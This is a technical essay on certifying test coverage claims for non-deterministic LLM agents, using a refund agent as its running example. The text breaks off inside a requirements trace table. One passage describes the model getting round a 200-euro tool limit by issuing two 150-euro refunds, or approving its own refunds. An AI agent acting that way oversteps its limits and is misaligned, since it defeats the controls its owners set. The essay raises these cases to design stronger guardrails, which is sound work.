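# Certifying test coverage claims for AI agents whose behaviour is non-deterministic

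## What a coverage claim says, and why AI agents are hard to certify

Test coverage is the share of items on a list that a set of tests has exercised. The items may be requirements, branches of code, tools or conditions of use. A coverage claim states the share for one such list, for example that the tests reached 94% of the branches in a program. In certification, somebody outside the development team examines such claims and vouches for them, so that an airline, a regulator or a customer can rely on the system without repeating the work. Engineers developed these methods for hand-written programs that do the same thing each time they get the same input.

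An AI agent is a language model together with its instructions, its tools and the ordinary code that lets it act in several steps. Nobody wrote the model's behaviour by hand, and the agent may act differently the next time it gets the same request.

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent can look up the order, look up the refund policy, issue a refund, send an email, change an address or hand the conversation over to a person. These six tools are conventional code, but a language model chooses which to call, in what order and with what values. The agent's vendor states that its tests "cover 100% of requirements".

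The shop learns little from this statement. It doesn't give the number of requirements, which could be four or sixty. A requirement is a stated condition the agent must meet, along with the situations it applies to and the failure rate allowed. The statement also omits the number of runs, where a run is one execution of the agent on one test situation, or scenario. If the agent wrongly pays out on one late return in twenty, a single run of a late-return scenario will pass 95% of the time, and the vendor will then tick off that requirement. Nor does the statement identify the grader, which is whatever decided that the run passed. A rule that checks the payments database and a second language model that reads the agent's closing email can disagree about the same run, because the email may promise a refund that was never sent. Finally, the shop cannot tell which operating conditions the tests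 represent. Tests with polite customers writing in English and a system that always responds reveal little about how the agent will behave on a December evening when the order lookup keeps timing out.

### How conventional assurance uses coverage

Civil aviation has a well-developed model for such claims. DO-178C, the standard for software aboard aircraft, grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The level determines which objectives developers must meet. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), developers write requirements at several levels of detail, the lowest detailed enough to code from. They also maintain traceability by recording links in both directions between each requirement and its code and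 tests, so a reviewer can find the requirement behind any test or piece of code.

The standard then requires two kinds of coverage. Requirements coverage concerns whether each requirement has tests and how well they exercise the behaviour it describes. Reviewers usually determine this by reading the tests beside the requirements. Structural coverage concerns which parts of the program the tests execute. Developers run their requirements-based tests while a tool records which code executes, then examine the code that never ran. The tests have to come from the requirements, because a team that writes tests merely to make lines execute can reach 100% structural coverage without learning anything about whether its requirements were complete.

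Structural coverage comes in several strengths. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran. Decision coverage counts whether each decision in the code came out both true and false. Level A software needs modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC, under which the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the shop's refund tool pays only when this expression is true:

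(order eligible and amount within limit) or person approved

It has three conditions, so there are eight combinations of true and false. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Order eligible | Amount within limit | Person approved | Refund goes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in eligibility, tests 1 and 3 only in the amount, and tests 3 and 4 only in approval. The outcome changes within each pair. Tests 1 and 2 alone would achieve decision coverage, but they would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the limit and written "order eligible or person approved". Test 3 would fail and reveal that mistake. All four tests would still pass if the programmer had typed a limit of 500 instead of the intended 50, provided the testers used amounts of 20 and 1,000.

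A measure like this suits certification because an outsider can check the count. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2014) notes that a vendor must demonstrate MC/DC to have highly critical avionics software certified. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), Hayhurst gives certification authorities a five-step procedure for checking the vendor's claim without a coverage tool. The list of items to be covered comes from the source code, so the vendor cannot shorten it.

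### What the percentage was for

In this tradition coverage is mainly a way of finding gaps. Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools, lists four reasons why code may stay unexecuted after requirements-based testing. A requirement may be missing, in which case someone writes it and tests it. A test may be missing and need to be added. The code may be dead and need to be removed. Or the code may belong to another configuration of the product, and the developer has to show that the configuration exists. If, years ago, a programmer had added an undocumented branch to the refund tool that waives the limit for staff accounts, tests drawn from the requirements would probably never execute it. The coverage report would list the branch as unexecuted, which a certifier would very much want to know.

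People also use coverage to decide when to stop testing. Testing could go on for ever, and according to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, the industry agreed on a limit based on coverage analysis. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes MC/DC as an aid to assessing whether the requirements-based testing was adequate. That is a judgement about the tests, and the coverage percentage does not estimate how often the software will fail.

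Suites with higher coverage might still catch more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five open-source Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random suites of fixed sizes from each program's own tests (1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, then 30, 100 and so on), 31,000 in all. For each suite, they measured statement coverage, decision coverage and a close relative of MC/DC. To measure how well each suite found faults, they used a tool that makes thousands of copies of a program with one small change in each, such as a reversed comparison, and counted how many altered copies the suite detected.

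Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage was a weaker guide to how many faults a suite catches when they compared only suites of the same size. When they ignored size, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of faults caught ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 across the five programs, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. But bigger suites cover more code and also catch more faults, and among suites of the same size the correlation was typically low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the type of coverage, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection little better than statement coverage did.

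From Inozemtseva and Holmes's experiment, it seems safe to conclude that low coverage points to a gap in the tests, and that high coverage is weak evidence that the tests are good at finding faults. They went further than their evidence when they concluded that aviation's MC/DC rule may add expense without necessarily adding quality. Their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, and some older studies had found that coverage and fault detection were linked only near the top of the scale. The experiment also didn't examine how coverage is used in aviation, where engineers go back to the requirements when they find unexecuted code. Eight of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had found some correlation that did not depend on suite size. Holmes later worked with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) on a way to estimate the chance that a suite meeting a coverage target detects a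 given fault.

### A component without a written design

Agents add two separate difficulties to those of ordinary software, and the more obvious one is that part of the system has no written design. The language model's behaviour comes from training on data and is encoded in a very large collection of numbers called weights. A programmer's code can be traced to the requirement it implements, but Dmitriev and colleagues write that a training algorithm sets the weights automatically and that mapping them to particular functions is practically impossible. They conclude that a trained model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. For example, a reviewer can point to the line of code that checks the limit in the shop's refund tool, but not to one that makes the model treat "it arrived damaged" as grounds for a refund.

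Requirements can still be linked to tests, because those links do not depend on reading the model. Structural coverage of the network is mostly uninformative, since almost any input executes all of its code. No agreed substitute exists yet. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent's tests are adequate, and that practitioners rely on project-specific judgements instead.

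### Why one run does not settle the next

The other difficulty is that an agent may pass a test and later fail it although nobody has changed the system, as Huo and colleagues observe. This would be true even if somebody could read the weights. A conventional program that passes a test will pass it again from the same input and starting state, so one run is enough.

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls this draw, so that the choice is random above zero, while at zero the software should always take the most likely token.

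Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how sampling at temperature 1.0, a common default, affects agents' consistency. Six models, all now rather old, each did 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1). The values they passed to those tools were less consistent, at 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final messages were identical. Variation in the choice of tools was associated with failure and variation in the values was not, but many of those values were search phrases and message wording. One of the values the refund agent passes is an amount of money, so the shop should be slow to assume that variation in its values is harmless.

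Setting the temperature to zero only partly removes the non-determinism. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but if it subtracts 10^20 from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this makes a model's output vary. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and it adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The same refund request can therefore get slightly different token probabilities on a quiet morning and a busy evening. These differences usually don't change the output, but when two tokens are almost tied, the model can pick a different one, and everything it writes afterwards builds on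 that choice.

The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab replaced the routines with ones whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

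That fix slows inference by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). It is available only to teams that run their own servers, so teams that rent a model have to accept some variation. Hosted services currently don't guarantee determinism, according to the benchmark paper *GYROval* (2026). It quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

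The amount of variation depends on what one measures. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs for GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero and about 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small models. Scores vary less than wording. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, repeated a question-answering test six times at temperature zero, and the total scores stayed within 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions out of 1,540. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, argues for temperature zero because it removes much of the variance and limits the rest to the few items where the model's top two options are nearly tied.

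The case is weaker for agents that work through many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models with two sets of surrounding code on 500 real software-repair tasks, ten times for each of twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero, and Bjarnason and colleagues report that lowering the temperature to zero never reduced the spread. The length of the task probably explains most of the difference from *M-GATE*. Runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and after that each agent was acting on its own earlier choices.

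Setting the temperature to zero can also change the agent under test. With the same surrounding code, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. A vendor who tests at zero to get repeatable results but ships at 1.0 has tested a different agent from the one customers will use.

Newer models' scores still vary between runs, though the variation can be small. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated whole evaluations three times and found standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Regrading the same recorded runs with a model as judge gave deviations of 0.95 and 0.79, so even an agent that behaved identically every time would have received varying scores. Differences of this size seldom matter for ranking models, but a small spread is weaker evidence about any single requirement, because the total can stay steady while individual scenarios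 switch between passing and failing. In the data of Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with its other set of surrounding code. In five attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 52.9% of tasks and all five times on only 15.5%. The verdict on more than a third of the tasks therefore depended on which attempt the tester looked at.

The agent's surroundings vary too. Huo and colleagues point out that tools return noisy or incomplete results and that an agent's own actions change its environment. These changes can easily spoil a test. If nobody resets the order database after the first run, the refund agent will find on its second run that the refund has already been paid, and the correct behaviour is now to refuse. A slow email service or an edited policy page can also make the agent take a different path.

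Repeated runs can measure the scatter from sampling, batching and flaky tools, provided that its causes stay roughly the same. Changes to the model are a different kind of problem, because runs made before a change measure only the earlier agent. The provider may replace the model under the same name, or move it to other machines, without telling the shop. Even a move can matter, since Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation may give a different result on another graphics processor or another version of the software library. If the model has changed since the vendor tested it, the claim of "100% of requirements" may not apply to the agent the shop now uses.

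## Which parts of an agent ordinary software assurance can cover

It is useful to divide an agent into conventional code and a learned component before testing it, because replacing the learned component leaves the code unchanged and its test results still hold. In the refund agent, the learned component is the language model. The conventional code consists of the six tools, the permission checks, and the loop that sends the conversation to the model and executes the model's tool calls. Dmitriev and colleagues divide airborne systems in the same way and apply the aviation standard DO-178C to the conventional parts without modification.

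The agent's instructions belong with its learned parts, even though a person wrote them. If they include "never refund more than 200 euros without approval", nothing enforces that rule except the model's tendency to follow instructions.

### Testing the code around the model

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services test agents below the level of whole conversations. The teams use three layers of tests from ordinary software engineering. Unit tests call a single component, such as the order lookup. Integration tests check that components work together, and acceptance tests run the complete agent on a task as a user would. The lower layers need fewer resources and run first, and each higher layer starts only when everything below it has passed.

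A language model is hard to use in integration tests because it is slow, costs money and may reply differently each time. Kohl and colleagues replace it with a mock, an object that accepts the same calls as the model but returns replies the tester wrote beforehand. To test the refund agent's loop, a tester could make the mock request a 250-euro refund on a particular order. The test would check that the loop calls the refund tool with that order and amount and passes the tool's refusal back. The result is the same every time. The tester can also script replies the real model might produce once in ten thousand conversations, such as a negative amount, a tool that doesn't exist, or the same request over and over.

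The checks work on a trace, which records each model call, memory access and tool call between a user's message and the agent's reply. One of the agents that Kohl and colleagues built assists drivers. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the test passes if the trace contains a call to the customer-update tool with that number. The wording of the agent's reply doesn't matter, so the same check works in German or Chinese.

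That test uses the real model, so a pass shows only that one run succeeded. Another test mixes the mock and the real model. The mock supplies scripted replies for the greeting and the diagnosis of the car, the real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres, and the test checks that the model books the right appointment. This is an easy way to get an agent into a rare situation, though the real model might never have produced the scripted replies.

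Kohl and colleagues report 96% coverage of statements and branches combined for the driver assistant. The tests executed 135 of 136 statements, but the coverage tool listed 6 of the 20 branches as only partly covered. If those six count as missed, the tests covered only 70% of the branches, but 149 of the 156 statements and branches combined, which matches the reported 96%. A reviewer should ask for separate figures for statements and branches. None of these statements or branches is inside the language model, so the percentage could stay the same with a much worse model.

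There is still little evidence that this approach saves work or catches more faults. Kohl and colleagues say that their developers found the causes of failures faster, but acknowledge making no measured comparison of development with and without such tests. A test with a mock also cannot show how often the real model gives a particular reply, only what the code does with it.

### Putting the refund limit in code

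Suppose the shop wants no refund above 200 euros without a person's approval. The vendor can put this rule in the refund tool:

refuse if amount > 200 and not approved

Three unit tests take both branches and check the boundary. A refund of 200.00 euros without approval should go through, 200.01 without approval should not, and 200.01 with approval should. The code is also short enough for a reviewer to check by reading it. Together, the tests and the review establish that the tool refuses any single unapproved refund above 200 euros. This holds whatever the model writes, even if a customer has manipulated the model, which no number of test conversations could establish.

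The guarantee holds only if the refund tool is the agent's sole way of paying out money and the value "approved" comes from the shop's own record of approvals. If the model supplies that value when it calls the tool, it can approve its own refunds.

Even with both conditions met, the shop can lose more than it intended. Say a customer wants 300 euros back for a broken coffee machine. The tool rejects the request, and the model then issues two refunds of 150 euros, each within the limit. Every unit test still passes, and branch coverage of the tool is still 100%. The model could also pay nothing but send an email promising that 300 euros is on its way, which the refund tool's limit can't prevent. Kohl and colleagues mention a Canadian airline that ended up liable after its chatbot promised customers discounts that weren't available.

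The rule limits a single action, while the shop cares about the outcome. A better version would be: "Without a recorded approval, the refunds on one order never add up to more than 200 euros." The tool now has to look up what the shop has already paid:

refuse if already refunded + amount > 200 and not approved

The new tests start from an order with 150 euros already refunded. The tool should pay another 50.00 euros and refuse 50.01 euros. Testers also need to send two requests at the same moment, because both could read a total of zero before either payment reaches the database. The shop has to decide whether the total should cover an order, a customer or a month, since a customer with four orders could still get 800 euros.

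The email needs its own rule, for example that no message may promise money unless the payments database shows the payment. Code can enforce part of this rule by generating refund confirmations from a fixed template that takes the amount from the database. But as long as the model writes any free text to customers, it can promise a refund in words that nobody foresaw, so the rule remains a requirement on the learned component. Paying customers who are entitled to a refund is also a requirement on the learned component, because a tool that refused every refund would still respect the limit.

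### Why one input covers a whole network

A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the result on. The code that does this is mostly loops over long lists of numbers, with very few branches, so a message about a broken kettle and a message full of insults run through nearly the same lines. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input achieved 100% code coverage for most of the networks they tested. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer argue that, in avionics too, the coverage percentage no longer separates good test sets from bad ones if one test case can reach 100%.

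The weights are also hard to trace to requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) explain in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that engineers would first have to break each requirement down into pieces detailed enough to code. They argue that people use networks precisely where this has failed, since otherwise they could have programmed the function by hand. For example, nobody has a complete list of the ways a customer might say that a parcel arrived damaged.

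Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing requirements to the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings. For a network that must recognise obstacles in cities, they would divide "city" into roundabouts, one-way streets and so on, and link each training picture to one of these. This seems workable for a company that trains its own network. A company that rents a language model usually has no access to the training data or settings, so it can trace requirements only to tests of the model.

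### Counting neurons instead of lines

Since code coverage fails for networks, Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold on at least one test ÷ all neurons

Random inputs that achieved 100% code coverage achieved less than 10% neuron coverage, so neuron coverage can at least still differ between test sets. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the neural network version of statement coverage.

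Neuron coverage, the percentage of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates above a chosen threshold, depends heavily on that threshold, so a vendor who can choose the threshold can largely determine the percentage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured it on eight networks, with outputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The same test images covered 86% of the neurons on average at a threshold of 0, and 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75.

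*DeepXplore* also uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It takes several networks trained for the same job and starts from an ordinary image on which they agree. It then changes the image in small steps to make one network disagree with the others and to activate inactive neurons. The disagreement serves as the grader, because if one driving network steers right where the others steer left, at least one is probably wrong. Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in 15 networks this way. One driving network correctly steered left when given a photograph, but steered right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker copy.

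*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) introduced four finer measures. The first three use the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. K-multisection neuron coverage divides that range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If a neuron's output ran from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, tests that produce outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of the five sections, or 40%. Neuron boundary coverage counts the regions above and below the range that the tests reach, so an output of 12 would cover this neuron's upper region. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions. Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

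Other measures are based on connections between neurons. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts the idea behind modified condition/decision coverage to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. One version requires tests in which a change of sign in the first neuron independently changes the sign of the second. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that reports this kind of coverage along with plain neuron coverage and the *DeepGauge* measures, so anyone who has the network can get the numbers fairly easily.

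### Whether neuron coverage helps to find faults

Ma and colleagues argued that higher coverage may mean a higher chance of finding defects. Their evidence comes from adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. For LeNet-4, a small network that reads handwritten digits, adding one set of these images raised 10,000-section coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. But it also doubled the test set from 10,000 to 20,000 images, and a larger test set can raise coverage on its own, as it did for Inozemtseva and Holmes's Java programs. The experiment also tested only whether images already known to cause errors increase coverage, not whether images selected for coverage reveal errors.

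In a short, preliminary study, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found adversarial images almost everywhere in the finely divided space that structural coverage criteria define, while natural images were very sparse. They concluded that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely due to the search for adversarial images. Such a search will find faults whether or not it also measures neuron coverage.

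Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested the link on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for making adversarial images and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. By varying the settings, they generated 2,095 test suites, each from 100 images. Their eight networks read digits, recognised objects or steered a car. They scored each suite's ability to find faults by the share of images that the network got wrong, and correlated this score with neuron coverage for each network, attack method and threshold.

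Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only two were strongly positive (at least 0.7). Those two (0.76 and 0.75) came from the same digit-reading network under one attack method. Under the other method, that network's corresponding correlations were −0.16 and −0.10. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural-looking images.

This is good evidence against making neuron coverage a target. It is weaker evidence against using it to measure an existing test suite, because the added term competes with the attack. As Harel-Canada and colleagues gave the term more weight, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%, roughly as one would expect when a search has two goals. They report a lack of correlation and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. They also counted only faults that adversarial images reveal.

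A separate experiment by Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, supports the same conclusion. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they retrained networks on tests generated to increase coverage, but the networks' quality did not rise with coverage. The coverage-driven tool was also less effective than an ordinary adversarial attack.

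Coverage measures still have defenders. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reaches some positive conclusions about them. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) bases coverage on how important each component is to the network's behaviour, and reports useful results on several networks and datasets. A 2023 measure called Neural Coverage also performed well in its developers' own experiments. However, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* finds that Neural Coverage violates two basic principles of coverage. Adding a test can lower the percentage, and reordering the tests can change it, which a certifier could hardly accept.

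*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises an objection that would apply even to better measures. High neuron coverage means the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training. If the training data lacked something that matters in use, the network may have no neurons for it, and the tests can achieve high coverage without testing it. I think this is the most serious problem for certification, because structural coverage helps to find just this kind of missing requirement in ordinary code.

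There is little evidence on whether test suites with higher neuron coverage find more faults in language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model past its safety training, produce significantly different neuron coverage from ordinary prompts. A detector based on neuron activity distinguished them with 93.61% accuracy. Such a detector could be a useful alarm, but these results don't show whether higher coverage helps a test suite find faults. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the use of neuron coverage on language models as largely unexplored.

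In a language model, a neuron produces an output for every token, and under the classic criterion it counts as covered if any of these outputs exceeds the threshold. Longer messages give each neuron more chances to exceed it, so a vendor might raise coverage just by writing longer test messages. A shop that rents its model normally can't observe the neurons at all.

### Proving a property for every input in a range

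A test checks one input at a time, while formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range. For example, a toy network might have one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons. The first neuron outputs the larger of x − 0.5 and 0, and the second outputs the larger of 0.5 − x and 0. The network adds the two outputs, and the property to prove is that the sum never exceeds 0.6.

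A verifier can start with rough bounds. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5, so the sum is at most 1, which isn't enough to prove the property. The verifier then splits the range at x = 0.5. The first neuron outputs zero below that point and the second outputs zero above it, so the sum is at most 0.5 in both parts. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many values of x between 0 and 1. This method, called branch and bound, can also produce an input that violates a property when the property is false. But every neuron of this type may need a split, so the number of cases can double with each one.

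The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural-network version uses small networks of 300 neurons each, which take in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and choose among five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One property engineers can state is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, at distances and speeds within given ranges. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) lists ACAS Xu as a success for verifiers such as Reluplex and Marabou.

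Durand and colleagues also describe formal verifiers as slow and limited to structurally simple networks that are smaller than real aerospace models. ResNet-50, an image classifier that Ma and colleagues tested in 2018, had about 94,000 neurons, and today's language models are far larger. Most of the verifiers' proofs concern small changes to individual pixels, which can represent sensor noise but not, for example, a change in brightness.

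Faster verifiers would not be enough for the refund agent, because somebody would still have to state the property to be proved. The input ranges for ACAS Xu are easy to write down because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can write down every message that asks for a late refund or every reply that promises money. A verifier might prove a property for every message that differs from a given one by a single word, but customers' messages differ in far more ways.

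Sampling can handle larger models because it doesn't depend on the weights. Durand and colleagues use a statistical verifier that treats the model as a black box. It samples situations from the declared operating conditions, concentrates on those where failures seem likely, and corrects for this uneven sampling when it estimates the probability of failure. They demonstrate the approach on a vision system for landing aircraft.

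A sampling-based certificate for a language model uses the same idea. The certifier writes down a procedure for generating requests, draws some at random, grades the responses and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The result might be that, with 95% confidence, the agent mishandles fewer than 2% of requests drawn this way. Durand and colleagues assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input, but this kind of certificate doesn't need that assumption if each draw includes a fresh run, because the bound then covers variation between runs as well as between requests.

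The guarantee is much weaker than a proof. It applies only to the procedure that generated the requests, the model version that answered them and the grader's definition of a mistake. It doesn't rule out failure on any particular request, and it doesn't cover a customer who keeps rewording a message until the agent pays, because those messages aren't drawn at random. This is another reason to put limits in the surrounding code. In the landing system that Durand and colleagues describe, conventional safety layers bound and monitor the network's output. A 2% rate of mistaken refund requests would likewise cost the shop much less if the refund tool capped the total.

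| Method | What it establishes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests and branch coverage of the tools | The tools respond correctly to the tested calls, and reviewers can see which branches never ran | Whether the model calls the right tool with the right values |
| Integration tests with a mock | The loop correctly carries out the scripted replies | How often the real model gives such replies |
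| Limit on a single refund, in code | No single unapproved refund exceeds 200 euros | Protection against split refunds or false promises |
| Limit on the total per order, in code | Unapproved refunds on one order never exceed 200 euros, if every payment goes through the tool | Truthful emails, or refunds for the customers entitled to them |
| Code coverage of the network | The network's program ran | Anything useful about the model's behaviour |
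| Neuron coverage | Which neurons the tests activated, at a chosen threshold | Whether the tests find faults or resemble real use |
| Formal verification | A stated property holds for every input in a stated range | Behaviour outside that range, or properties that nobody can express in numbers |
| Sampling-based certificate | A bound on the failure rate for requests drawn in a stated way, at a stated confidence | Success on any particular request, or safety against customers who search for failures |

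## Writing testable requirements and tracing each test to one

Code can enforce the refund agent's spending limit, but most of what the shop wants depends on the language model, and testers have to judge that from runs. To decide whether a run passed, they need a written requirement. If the shop has only an intention, such as "The agent should handle refunds properly," two testers could watch the same run and disagree about whether it passed. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of 355 papers, covers less work on requirements than on architecture and testing.

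### The five parts of a requirement

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) lists aviation's criteria for a good requirement. The requirement must be accurate, unambiguous, consistent, verifiable, traceable and detailed enough, and it must not introduce unintended functions. A requirement for an agent also needs numbers, because the agent may pass a test on one run and fail it on another. Huo and colleagues advise teams to state acceptance criteria as properties of the trajectory (the recorded steps of a run) or of the distribution of outcomes, rather than as the output of a single run.

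A requirement in this form has five parts. Here they are for the shop's wish that customers who are entitled to a refund should get it:

| Part | What it fixes | For eligible refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the agent must do or avoid | The customer receives the amount due under the refund policy, once, and the closing email gives that amount |
| Situations | When the requirement applies | A customer asks for money back on an order that qualifies under the policy |
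| Population of runs | Which runs the failure rate refers to | One fresh run on each request in a random sample of last quarter's qualifying requests, at the settings customers get |
| Tolerated failure rate | How often the agent may get it wrong | 15% |
| Confidence | How strong the evidence must be | 95% |

The population is easy to leave out, but the failure rate means little without it. Suppose the agent resolves 95% of ordinary returns correctly and 45% of returned gifts. If one in ten real requests concerns a gift, the agent gets 90% of requests right and meets the requirement. If half of the test requests concern gifts, the same agent scores 70% and fails.

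The confidence level limits how often an agent below the required rate can pass by luck. An agent with a true resolution rate of 80% will still resolve 86 or more requests out of 100 about 8% of the time. At 95% confidence, an agent whose true rate is below 85% must have at most a 5% chance of passing. The section on repeated tests covers how many runs this takes.

### The refund agent's four requirements

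R1: No customer receives more than 200 euros on an order without approval.

R2: The agent resolves at least 85% of eligible refund requests correctly, shown at 95% confidence.

R3: The agent discloses another customer's data in at most 1 conversation in 1,000, shown at 95% confidence.

R4: The agent treats customers fairly.

R1 allows no failures, and no number of successful runs can show that a failure rate is exactly zero. Aravantinos and Diehl note that nobody can expect a neural network to pass 100% of its tests, so code should enforce a requirement like R1 if possible. The refund tool's limit per order already enforces R1, so a reviewer checks that all payments go through the tool, and this check replaces a confidence level.

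R3 needs a definition of "data". An address counts, but the shop also has to decide whether the agent may confirm that someone is a customer. The shop also needs to specify which conversations R3 covers. Few people ask about other customers in ordinary conversations, so the agent could easily meet R3 there and still disclose data to one in three people who try to trick it. If R3 covers only ordinary conversations, the shop needs another requirement for deliberate attempts. It should also calculate how many disclosures it is accepting. With 20,000 conversations a month, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 20 disclosures every month.

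Nobody can test R4 as it stands. A testable version could require that the share of eligible requests resolved correctly differ by at most 5 percentage points between customers who write in German and customers who write in Dutch. This is better than requiring the same decision in 95% of cases where two requests differ only in the customer's name. An agent that resolves each request correctly with probability 85% will treat two identical requests differently about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), so it would fail that requirement without any bias. The group comparison covers only one meaning of fairness, and the shop may care more about another, such as equal patience with people who write badly. Until the shop has chosen a meaning, the entry for R4 should be "untested".

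### The trace table

In ordinary code, a trace is often just a comment above a function with the number of a requirement, as Aravantinos and Diehl describe. The link between an agent's requirement and its tests needs more detail, because the result also depends on the grader, the number of runs and the version of the agent. Suppose the vendor keeps this table:

| Requirement | Scenarios | Grader | Runs | Result | Agent version |
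|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | T1–T5: payments at the limit and just above it, split refunds, simultaneous requests | Rule that checks the payments database | 5 tests of the tool alone | 5 passes | May |
| R2 | T6: polite request to refund a kettle returned after ten days | Language model that reads the closing email | 1 | Pass | March |
| R3 | None | – | – | – | – |
| R4 | T7: angry customer receives a courteous reply | Language model that reads the reply | 1 | Pass | May |
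| None | T8: customer threatens a bad review and the agent offers a 10-euro voucher | Rule that searches the reply for "voucher" | 1 | Pass | May |

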